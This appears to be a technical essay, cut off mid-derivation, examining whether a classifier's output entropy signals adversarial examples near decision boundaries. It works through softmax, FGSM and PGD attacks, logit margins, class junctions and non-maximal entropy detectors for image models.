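# Output entropy as a sign of adversarial examples near decision boundaries, and how it changes during an iterative attack

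## Classifiers, entropy and iterative attacks: the background

Output entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the possible classes. It is near zero when almost all the probability is on one class, and high when several classes share it. Researchers often read high entropy as a sign that the input lies near a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Some also read it as a sign of an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. An input that nobody has perturbed is called clean. A common extension of this view is that entropy rises with each step of an iterative attack.

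Researchers have studied how to make and detect adversarial examples most extensively with images, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Three datasets recur: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a far larger set of photographs).

### From pixels to probabilities

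An image classifier takes an input $x$, a long list of pixel values, and computes a raw score for each of $K$ classes. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax preserves the order of the logits and depends only on the differences between them, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If a ten-class model gives one class a logit of 6.8 and the other nine a logit of 0, the leading class gets a probability of 0.99. Halving the model's logits on every input would lower that probability to 0.77 without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein (2020) show more generally, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*,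 that rescaling the logits changes a classifier's probabilities but not its decisions.

All the inputs that the model assigns to one class make up that class's decision region, and the regions meet at decision boundaries. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of inputs where $z_i = z_j$. With more than two classes, the boundaries that matter for attacks are ties for the highest score, because crossing a tie between "cat" and "dog" for fourth place doesn't change the prediction. Three or more regions meet at a junction, where their classes all tie for the highest score. A junction of $k$ classes must satisfy $k-1$ equalities at once (Kiseleva, 2026, *Boundary-Aware Quantization*).

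The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the next highest. It is zero on a boundary, but it is not itself a distance. To get one, Kiseleva divides the gap between two logits by the rate at which that gap changes with the input:

$$\rho_{ab}(x) = \frac{|z_a(x) - z_b(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_a(x) - z_b(x)) \rVert_2}$$

This is a first-order estimate, exact only if the gap changes at a constant rate. With a margin of 6, the boundary is half a unit away if the gap shrinks by 12 per unit of movement, and three units away if it shrinks by 2.

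In ordinary networks, the decision boundary is close to clean images in many directions. Paiton and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images and looked for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to that direction, and so on. With a normally trained network, they found more than 50 such directions before the changes became visible, compared with about 20 for a network that had undergone adversarial training. Adversarial training means training on attacked inputs so that small perturbations change the output less.

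### Entropy in nats

For a vector of probabilities $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

with a term counting as zero when $p_i = 0$. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats. Three outputs of a ten-class model fix the scale:

| Output | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One class at 0.99, the other nine sharing 0.01 equally | $-0.99 \ln 0.99 + 0.01 \ln 900$ | 0.078 |
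| Two classes at 0.5, the rest at zero | $\ln 2$ | 0.693 |
| All ten classes at 0.1 | $\ln 10$ | 2.303 |

The last value is the maximum for ten classes; for $K$ classes the maximum is $\ln K$. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of candidate classes, which is about 1.08 in the confident case, 2 in the tie and 10 in the uniform case. The top probability alone does not determine the entropy. In the confident case, if all of the remaining 0.01 goes to a single runner-up, the entropy falls from 0.078 to 0.056.

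### Attacks in one step and in many

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L(x, y) = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true label. An attacker with access to the network can do the reverse: hold the weights fixed and change the input so that the loss goes up. The simplest way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

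$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The attack moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to the input that the attack may make.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes have such large effects. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and a budget of 0.25 give a shift of 19.6. As shown above, a lead of 6.8 was enough for 99 percent confidence. They hypothesized that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. In their best-known demonstration, a budget of 0.007, the size of the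 smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet's answer from panda to gibbon. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness:

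$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\right)$$

At each iteration, the attack recomputes the gradient at the current point, takes a step of size $\alpha$, and applies the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$, which limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most $\varepsilon$. (The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. For MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255, they used a budget of 8 and 7 steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel that starts at its clean value and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit before the last step.

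PGD produces a sequence of inputs, $x^0, x^1, \dots, x^T$, along which we can track how entropy changes during an attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded this sequence for 3,000 correctly classified images per model from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Durgule also recorded the loss at every step and the step at which the predicted label first became wrong. That step can come very early. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that an undefended ImageNet network misclassified images after a median of three steps, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of a quarter of that.

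### What the attacker is after

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The targeted formula replaces the true label $y$ with the target class $t$ and flips the sign, so that the attack lowers $L(x, t)$ instead of raising $L(x, y)$. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a version that targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, to avoid trivial successes such as changing the label from one breed of wolf-like dog to another.

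Targeted attacks need more distortion than untargeted ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* compares adversarial examples across image resolutions. In its 2026 experiments on one dataset, targeted attacks needed 3.8 times as much distortion as untargeted ones at the lowest resolution and 2.25 times as much at the highest, measured as mean squared error and averaged over targets.

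The choice of where the attack stops matters more for entropy. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat every attack as a compromise between a bad enough error and a small enough change, and sort attacks by which of the two they hold fixed. One family fixes a budget for the size of the change and searches for the worst error within it. The other searches for the smallest change that makes the label wrong. Maximising the error favours confident mistakes and large perturbations, while minimising the change gives up some of that confidence.

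Standard PGD is a fixed-budget attack that maximises the loss, so it keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped. Doldo and colleagues point out that the PGD code in three widely used libraries never checks whether the attack has succeeded, so it always runs every step. An attack that fools the network at step 3 of 20 therefore keeps increasing the loss for 17 more steps. They observe that cross-entropy is highest when the model gives a wrong label with full confidence. Strictly, the loss depends only on the true class's probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, however the rest is divided among the other classes. Their version of PGD uses the same update rule but stops at the first wrong label, so it can end at a quite different point.

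Minimum-distance attacks are designed to end close to the decision boundary. DeepFool, as Wiyatno and colleagues describe it, treats the boundaries around the current input as flat, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 percent to make sure the input crosses the boundary. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its perturbations were a fifth the size of FGSM's.

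The two families came from researchers with different aims. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, recounts that the researchers who coined the term "adversarial examples" were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would flip a label and expected the picture's background to alter, but the changes were nearly invisible. Security researchers wanted to know how much damage a determined attacker could do to a system. The review argues that attacks that maximise confidence in the wrong class suit this purpose better, and it calls the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed a misconception.

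### The argument from boundaries to entropy

The case for entropy as a warning sign joins these pieces together in four steps:

1. A successful attack must carry the input across a decision boundary.
2. Inputs near a decision boundary have high output entropy, and inputs near several boundaries have higher entropy still.
3. Each further step of an iterative attack brings the input nearer to one or more boundaries.
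4. So entropy rises with the number of iterations, and high entropy marks an input as adversarial.

Step 1 follows from the definitions if the model classified the clean input correctly, because an input that starts in the right region and ends in a wrong one must have crossed a decision boundary. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this crossing in the space of a network's last hidden layer, where the boundary between any two classes is flat. The input need not land on the boundary, since a single attack step can jump over it.

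Softmax makes step 2 appealing. When two classes tie for the top and the others are negligible, the entropy is 0.693 nats; a three-way tie gives 1.099, and a tie among all ten classes gives the maximum, 2.303. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023), which is about copying a model using only its answers, states as an intuition that a model gives several classes similar confidence near a boundary, so entropy is usually larger there. Its method builds inputs by directly increasing the entropy, and these inputs do gather near the boundaries, but step 2 is the converse claim, that inputs near a boundary have high entropy.

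Active learning, which selects the unlabelled examples most worth labelling, also uses something like step 2. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) weights its choices by entropy to concentrate on boundaries. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) distinguishes two rules more carefully: a small gap between the top two probabilities identifies examples near the boundary, whereas entropy measures spread over all the classes.

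*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) describes step 3 almost literally. According to the paper, an attack with few iterations approximates the boundary as a straight line and mislocates it, while one with more iterations keeps correcting its direction and gradually approaches the true boundary. The paper's attacks are unusual because they produce images that one chosen network still recognises but others do not, so the description does not necessarily apply to PGD.

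Past work on detectors has used Step 4 as a working assumption. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports an early proposal to detect attacks with a Bayesian network, a model that estimates its own uncertainty, on the grounds that adversarial examples carry more uncertainty than clean data. *ADDMU* (2022) suggests that ordinary attacks mostly stop near boundaries and that existing detectors could be relying on this.

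The conclusion in step 4 makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that entropy rises with iterations, which concerns one input followed through one attack. The second is that high entropy marks adversarial inputs, which compares attacked inputs with clean ones and assumes that clean inputs mostly have low entropy. For example, an attack could raise the entropy of every image it touches from 0.05 to 0.30 nats and still go unnoticed if enough clean images have an entropy of 0.5 nats. The usual score for this comparison is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random attacked input above a random clean one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. A value below 0.5 means that attacked inputs tend to score lower than clean ones, which is why *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*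 (2024) ran one of its tests twice, assuming first that attacked inputs would be more uncertain and then that they would be less uncertain.

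## What entropy implies about distance to a single boundary

Step 2 of the argument links nearness to a decision boundary with high entropy. An input exactly on a boundary provably has an entropy of at least 0.693 nats. But the argument holds only if entropy is also high near a boundary and low elsewhere, and neither follows from the proof.

### The floor on the boundary

Probabilities sum to one, so classes that tie for the highest probability, as they do on a boundary, can have at most 1/2 each. Call the highest probability $p_{\max}$. No class has a smaller $-\ln p_i$ than the leading class, and entropy is the average of $-\ln p_i$, so

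$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i(-\ln p_i) \;\ge\; -\ln p_{\max} \;\ge\; \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

The first inequality holds for every output and the second for any tie at the top. An even split between two classes, with nothing left for the others, meets the bound exactly. (Ties of three or more classes have higher floors.)

The bound implies that an input with an entropy below $\ln 2$ (0.693 nats) is not on a boundary. Its top probability must also be above 1/2. For a given top probability above 1/2, both the entropy and the logit margin are smallest when a single runner-up holds all the remaining probability. An output with entropy below $\ln 2$ therefore has at least the margin of a two-class output with the same entropy, whatever the number of classes. This minimum margin grows as entropy falls, from about 0.9 at 0.60 nats to 2.3 at 0.30 nats and 5 at 0.04 nats.

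### High entropy well inside a region

The converse fails as soon as there are more than two classes. Suppose a ten-class model gives one class a probability of 0.70 and the other nine 0.033 each. The entropy is

$$-0.70 \ln 0.70 + 0.30 \ln 30 \approx 1.27 \text{ nats}$$

This is nearly twice the entropy of an even two-way tie. Yet the leading class is 21 times as probable as any rival, so the logit margin is $\ln 21$, or about 3. A detector that ranked inputs by entropy would place this input closer to a boundary than an evenly tied input, which lies on one. The margin depends only on the leading class and its strongest rival, whereas the entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the losing classes.

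With two classes there is only one rival, and the problem disappears. On Waterbirds, a two-class set of bird photographs, *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) notes that entropy and top probability rank images exactly as the margin does. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) gives an approximation for two classes close to a tie:

$$H \approx \ln 2 - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

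Here $\delta$ is the gap between the two probabilities. Because the gap is squared, entropy changes very little near a tie. A 60–40 split has a gap of 0.2, which lowers the entropy by only 0.02 nats, from 0.693 to 0.673. So even where the ranking is perfect, entropy poorly distinguishes an input on the boundary from one slightly off it.

### From margin to distance

Entropy can at best recover the margin, and Kiseleva's first-order estimate of distance also needs the slope, the norm of the margin's gradient. Three two-class examples set the estimated distance beside the entropy:

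| Logit margin | Slope | Estimated distance | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.66 |

The first input has a very confident prediction and is very close to the boundary. The third has almost the entropy of a tie but is a hundred times further away. Entropy approaches a value of at least $\ln 2$ as an input moves towards a boundary, because the network's output is continuous. In a steep network, however, almost all of the rise can happen in the last small fraction of the distance.

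In one idealised case, entropy gives the distance to the boundary if a scale factor $\alpha$ is known. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) analyses two equally common classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds of equal width. The best possible classifier assigns one class the probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$, where $r$ is the signed distance from the boundary and $\alpha$ is the distance between the clouds' centres divided by their variance. Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient gives the exact distance, and entropy falls steadily as $|r|$ grows. Converting entropy to distance requires $\alpha$ because the same distance can produce different entropies. At a distance of 0.5, the entropy is 0.58 nats if $\alpha$ is 2 and 0.09 nats if $\alpha$ is 8.

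Without such a model of the data, a bound on the network's steepness can still turn a margin into a safe radius. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a short proof. For a rival to overtake the leader, the leader's fall and the rival's rise must together make up the whole margin. If the vector of logits moves by a total length $d$, those two changes can add up to at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. Now let $L$ be the most that the logits can move per unit of change in the input (the Lipschitz constant). Then no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can flip the label if

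$$\text{margin} > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

Combined with the entropy bound, this means that an input with an output entropy of 0.04 nats is safe within a radius of about $3.5/L$, or 0.035 if $L$ is 100. The 3.5 comes from the entropy, but the radius depends just as much on $L$, which does not appear in the output.

Kalita and Singh also avoid $L$ by measuring how far six mild changes, such as rotation, blur and JPEG compression, move the logits on a set of calibration images. They certify test images whose margins exceed a threshold based on those movements. The failure rate stayed within its guaranteed limit in all 84 runs, but the guarantee covers only those six changes, and an attacker can use others.

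### Temperature and label smoothing

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, usually to bring its stated confidence into line with its accuracy. Here is its effect on the entropy of the earlier ten-class output, with one logit at 6.8 and nine at 0:

| Temperature | Logit margin | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
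| 1 | 6.8 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.99999 | 0.0002 |

All three rows describe the same image at the same distance from a single boundary. The margin divided by the gradient is also the same in each row, because the constant scales both equally.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) describes how the output becomes uniform as the multiplier on the logits shrinks to zero, and how all the probability moves to a single class as the multiplier grows without limit. So if an input has one leading class, adjusting the temperature can give its output any entropy strictly between zero and $\ln K$. If the input is on a boundary, at least two classes tie for the highest probability, and no temperature can bring the entropy below $\ln 2$.

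Temperature can even change which of two inputs has the higher entropy. The earlier output, with 0.70 on one class and 0.033 on each of nine others, has an entropy of 1.27 nats, while an 80–20 split between two classes has 0.50. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The first output then has 0.98 on its leading class and an entropy of 0.14 nats, while the second has 0.94 and 0.22. The top probabilities have also switched order, so Kalita and Singh's remark that temperature scaling doesn't change how the top probability ranks inputs is right for two classes but not always for ten. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the logit margins, which are 3.04 and 1.39 before the temperature is halved.

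A rule such as "flag everything above 0.5 nats" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed distance from the boundary. Users have to reset the threshold for each model and after each recalibration. Comparing two models' average entropies also doesn't show which has the closer boundaries.

Ordinary training choices also produce differences of this kind. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) points out that gradient descent often gives the last layer very large weights when the training classes are separable, which inflates the predicted probabilities. The loss function also matters in Panahi and colleagues' two-cloud model, where cross-entropy training gives a logit of $\alpha r$ and squared-error training on targets of $-1$ and $+1$ gives $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$. Both give the same boundary, but the second logit stays between $-1$ and $1$, so passing it through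 the usual sigmoid function would keep the entropy above 0.58 nats at any distance from the boundary.

Label smoothing raises the entropy by design. It takes a share $a$ of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the target becomes $1 - a + a/K$ for the true class and $a/K$ for every other. With $a = 0.1$ and ten classes, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01, and a network that matches them exactly has an entropy of 0.50 nats and a margin of 4.5. With a thousand classes, the entropy is 1.01 nats and the margin is 9.1, so a smoothed ImageNet model could fit its training images perfectly and still have an entropy above $\ln 2$ on every one. Without smoothing, a perfect fit would give an entropy close to zero. Smoothing also changes the weights and so may move the boundary, but the rise in entropy is not evidence that the boundary has moved.

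When logits are large, the softmax hides differences between them. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two images from CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The network classified the first correctly with a top probability of 1.0. For the second, it ranked the true class 27th, but its top probability was still 0.998, so the entropy was at most 0.024 nats. The negative free energy $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, a score computed from the raw logits, separated the two clearly, at 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second. This score doesn't measure distance to the boundary either, because adding 5 to every logit would raise it by 5 without moving the image or the boundary.

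### Outputs along lines between images

Moving in a straight line from one image to another can show the output crossing a boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) did this in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, with a 12-layer network that told ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network used 200 wavelet coefficients summarising each image and reached 84 percent accuracy. For most pairs of images, both ends were far from the boundary and the line between them crossed it once. Lines with several crossings were less common, and occurred more often between test images than between training images.

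This network had only two classes, so its entropy depends only on its two softmax outputs. Along a line that crosses the decision boundary once, entropy peaks at 0.693 nats, where both outputs equal 0.5. The simple claim is based on this pattern. Entropy also falls again as an input moves past the crossing.

Of the lines between pairs of correctly classified ship images, 11 percent left the "ship" region, so the entropy along those lines must have peaked at $\ln 2$ at least twice. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also drew lines between points on the boundary. The output did not stay at 0.5 all along these lines, as it would have if the boundary were flat.

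They then tested the first-order distance estimate against the nearest boundary point they could find by numerical optimisation. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was too small by a factor of about 2. Further out, it was too small by a larger factor, sometimes 20 or more. The gradient was more useful as a search direction. Following it until the label changed gave distances that averaged 1.06 times the true distance, although for 7 percent of the images the search left the range of valid images before the label changed.

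The estimate can also be too large. For the squared-error logit in Panahi and colleagues' model, dividing the logit by its slope gives $\sinh(\alpha r)/\alpha$ instead of the true distance $r$. With $\alpha = 2$ and a true distance of 2, the estimate is 13.6. This happens because the logit has flattened out at the input, so its slope there is smaller than it is nearer the boundary.

In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) search for points on the boundary itself. They start with two inputs on opposite sides and repeatedly halve the segment between them, stopping when the two classes' probabilities differ by less than 0.0001. By the bound above, the entropy there is at least 0.693 nats. They argue that adversarial examples, by contrast, are close to the boundary but not on it.

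### Margins against measured distances

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested the link between margin and distance in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. For 32 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, they used a minimum-distance attack with no limit on its budget to estimate how far each of 10,000 test images was from the boundary. They then compared the rankings by distance and by logit margin using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

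Tau was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the models. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.85 means that the two rankings agree on about 92 percent of all pairs of images. The remaining two models had values of 0.43 and 0.28, the latter meaning agreement on only 64 percent of pairs. The margin was also good at picking out clean images with a boundary within 8/255, with an AUROC of 0.93 or more in the 30 models, but only 0.83 and 0.67 in the other two. (This is a different task from spotting images that someone has already attacked.)

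So the margin often ranks images well within one model, but its scale differs between models. Catching 95 percent of the vulnerable images took a margin threshold of 1.42 in one model and 11.04 in another. If a single runner-up held all the remaining probability, those margins would correspond to entropies of 0.49 and 0.0002 nats. In the second model, almost all of the attack's endpoints, which lie just across the boundary, had margins below 0.06. That model's top two classes were therefore nearly tied at the boundary, but it could be nearly certain about an image within 8/255 of it.

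Ngnawé and colleagues showed that limiting a network's steepness is not enough to make margins rank distances correctly. A Lipschitz bound caps an input's margin at a given distance but allows any smaller margin, so a distant input can still have a smaller margin than a close one. They suggest that the ranking holds when the network's internal features preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that cross the boundary. Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter may be related. For the two weak models, the features contained information about distance that the margin had lost, and a small extra network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained to predict distance from the features raised tau from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

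These results come from adversarially trained models. In ordinary networks, nearly every image is close to a boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that distances meaningfully distinguish images there. Researchers still use the margin more widely as a substitute for distance. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, select inputs with small margins for both image and language models because they cannot compute the distance directly.

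The evidence for the margin does not necessarily apply to entropy, because the two can rank the same images differently when there are more than two classes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a moderate rank correlation, about 0.39, between entropy and the distance from an image's features to the average features of a class. But an image can move away from that average parallel to the boundary, without getting any closer to the boundary.

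## Several boundaries at once: ties, junctions and the spread among losing classes

The floor of $\ln 2$ under a two-way tie extends to larger ties. When $k$ classes tie for the highest probability, none of them can have more than $1/k$, so

$$H(p) \;\ge\; -\ln p_{\max} \;\ge\; \ln k$$

The entropy is at least 1.099 nats at a junction of three classes, 1.386 at a junction of four, and 2.303 when ten classes tie. An output with entropy below 1.099 nats therefore cannot come from a junction.

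High entropy does not imply that an input is near a decision boundary, and the logit margin possible at a given entropy grows with the number of classes. A ten-class model reaches 1.099 nats, the entropy of an even three-way tie, with a probability of about 0.75 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, which leaves a logit margin of 3.3. A thousand-class model reaches the same entropy with 0.89 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the others, which leaves a margin of 9.

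### Why paths miss junctions

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The equation $z_a = z_b$ removes one dimension, so the boundary between two classes has 3,071. A junction of $k$ classes has $k-1$ such equations, which leaves 3,070 dimensions for a triple junction and 3,063 for a ten-way tie. Lee and colleagues define a classifier's whole boundary as the union of its two-class boundaries, so a junction is a place where several of those boundaries overlap.

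In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) use the rule that two flat sets in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space, and otherwise typically miss. In a 3,072-dimensional input space, a one-dimensional path therefore has just enough dimensions to meet a two-class boundary, which has 3,071, but is one short for a triple junction, which has 3,070. Similarly, a ball thrown across a room hits a wall, but almost never the exact line where two walls meet. An attack that heads for the nearest boundary therefore reaches a tie between two classes, unless something steers it towards a third.

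Fort and colleagues searched for ties between classes by taking random flat slices of the input space and adjusting an image within each slice until the network's output was as close as possible to a chosen target, such as 1/3 on each of three classes. They used a CIFAR-10 network with over 90 percent accuracy and targets up to equal probability on all ten classes. Inputs with nearly maximal entropy therefore exist, but Fort and colleagues found them by explicitly aiming for a tie.

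On a two-dimensional slice, triple junctions show up as isolated points, because 2 and 3,070 add up to 3,072. A four-way junction needs one more equation and is unstable. Kiselev illustrates this with four logits on a slice with coordinates $u$ and $v$:

$$u, \quad v, \quad -u, \quad -v+\delta$$

When $\delta = 0$, all four classes tie at the origin. Any small positive $\delta$ splits this four-way tie into two three-way ties, at $(-\delta/2,\, \delta/2)$ and $(\delta/2,\, \delta/2)$, joined by a two-class boundary of length $\delta$. Kiselev studied quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits and so shifts the logits slightly. In a small digit classifier, the largest visible rearrangements of the boundary from one precision to the next occurred at triple junctions, which occupied 12, 34 and 17 grid cells in the three transitions examined.

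The split hardly affects the entropy. With $\delta = 0.1$, the entropy is 1.385 nats at each new node, compared with 1.386 at the old one. The fourth class's probability gets close to zero only when $\delta$ reaches about 4, where the entropy is 1.13 nats. By the counting rule, exact ties among three or more classes are rare, but high entropy need not be. Entropy is high wherever several logits are within about one unit of the largest, and a path can pass through such a region without hitting the junction inside it.

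The size of that neighbourhood depends on how steep the network is. Panahi and colleagues extend their model of Gaussian clouds to three or more classes whose centres are equally far apart. The difference between any two logits is then $\alpha$ times the distance to the boundary between those classes. With three classes, the boundaries meet at a point where the entropy is 1.099 nats. Half a unit from that point along one boundary, the entropy is 1.03 nats if $\alpha$ is 2 and 0.76 nats if $\alpha$ is 8.

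### Many boundaries nearby without a tie

An image can also be close to several boundaries in different directions, with no junction near it. This seems to be usual for an ordinary network. Paiton and colleagues searched for boundaries in mutually perpendicular directions and, for all 100 of their images, found one within a distance of 0.5 in each of the first ten directions (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

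They also recorded which class lay across the boundary in each of 50 directions and measured the variety of those labels by their entropy, which is different from output entropy. This label entropy would be zero if an image had only one neighbouring class. Its average for each image class ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks. Adversarial training raised label entropy for eight of the ten classes in one architecture and for six in a larger one, even though the training also pushed the boundaries further away. Having many neighbouring classes is therefore a separate property from being close to them.

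Neither property requires a spread-out output. Suppose three classes each have a logit 5 below the top class's, and each gap shrinks by 50 per unit of movement in its own direction. To first order, three boundaries then lie within 0.1 of the image, yet the entropy is only 0.12 nats.

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, found single perturbations that change the classification of many images at once. One perturbation, added to 160 different images, could make the model assign each image its own randomly chosen ImageNet class. Fort used this to estimate how many confident regions surround an image. If a perturbation moves each image into a confident region of a random class, the chance of hitting all $n$ targets among $C$ classes is $(1/C)^n$, so there must be at least $C^n$ regions. With a thousand classes and a hundred images, that is $10^{300}$. The estimate is rough because it assumes that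 the regions around different images are unrelated. The perturbations were also well above the usual limit of 8/255.

In another of Fort's experiments, scaling one perturbation from one to five times its original strength took an image of an airplane through five chosen classes in turn. The probability of each class peaked near its own multiple. Because entropy can fall again between label changes, it may peak several times along a path that crosses many boundaries instead of rising steadily.

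### Splitting entropy into two parts

Total entropy mixes two facts about an output: how much probability the leading class has, and how the other classes share the remainder. An exact identity separates them. Write $p$ for the top probability, and divide each losing class's probability by $1-p$ so that the losers' shares $q_i$ sum to one. Substituting $(1-p)\,q_i$ into the definition of entropy gives

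$$H = \underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{h(p)} \;+\; (1-p)\,N, \qquad N = -\sum_{i} q_i \ln q_i$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of a two-class output with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. $N$ is the non-maximal entropy, the entropy of the losing classes' probabilities rescaled to sum to one. It ranges from zero, when one losing class has all the remaining probability, to $\ln(K-1)$, when all the losing classes share it equally.

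| Ten-class output | $h(p)$ | $N$ | $(1-p)N$ | Total $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on one class, 0.033 on each of nine | 0.611 | 2.197 | 0.659 | 1.270 |
| Two-way tie | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Three-way tie | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.462 | 1.099 |
| Ten-way tie | 0.325 | 2.197 | 1.978 | 2.303 |

More than half of the 0.70 output's entropy comes from how the remaining probability is spread among the nine losing classes, and its $h(p)$ is lower than the two-way tie's.

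When $p$ is at least 1/2, the margin is at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a low $h(p)$ guarantees a wide margin. A high $h(p)$ doesn't guarantee a narrow one, since an output with 0.5 on one class and the rest spread evenly over nine others has the largest possible $h(p)$ and a margin of 2.2. Below 1/2, $h(p)$ falls as $p$ decreases, and a ten-way tie has the same $h(p)$ as an output with 0.90 on one class.

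Non-maximal entropy shows how many losing classes are level with one another, but not how far they are below the top class. It is 2.197 both for the 0.70 output, where all nine losing classes are 3 logits below the top class, and for the ten-way tie, where all ten logits are equal.

### Non-maximal entropy as a detector

*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, by Pang, Du and colleagues, introduced non-maximal entropy in 2017 and built a defence on it. The defence trains the network to give clean images a high non-maximal entropy and treats a low value as suspicious, which reverses the usual reading of entropy.

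The reasoning is easiest to follow with three classes and a last hidden layer of two units. Each image is then a point on a plane, and three rays from a common junction divide the plane into three regions, one for each class. The ray between classes 2 and 3 can be extended backwards through the junction into the region of class 1. Classes 2 and 3 have equal logits along this extension, so non-maximal entropy takes its highest value there, $\ln 2$. On either side of the extension, one of the two logits is larger than the other and the non-maximal entropy is lower.

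The paper's Lemma 1 shows more generally that non-maximal entropy depends only on the gaps between the losing logits, so it stays constant along any path that keeps those gaps fixed. It reaches its maximum exactly when all the losing logits are equal.

Theorem 1 then considers an attacker who has to keep the gaps fixed. The point slides along its path until the leading class ties with its strongest rival. At that moment the leader's probability is

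$$\frac{1}{2+\sum_i e^{-g_i}}$$

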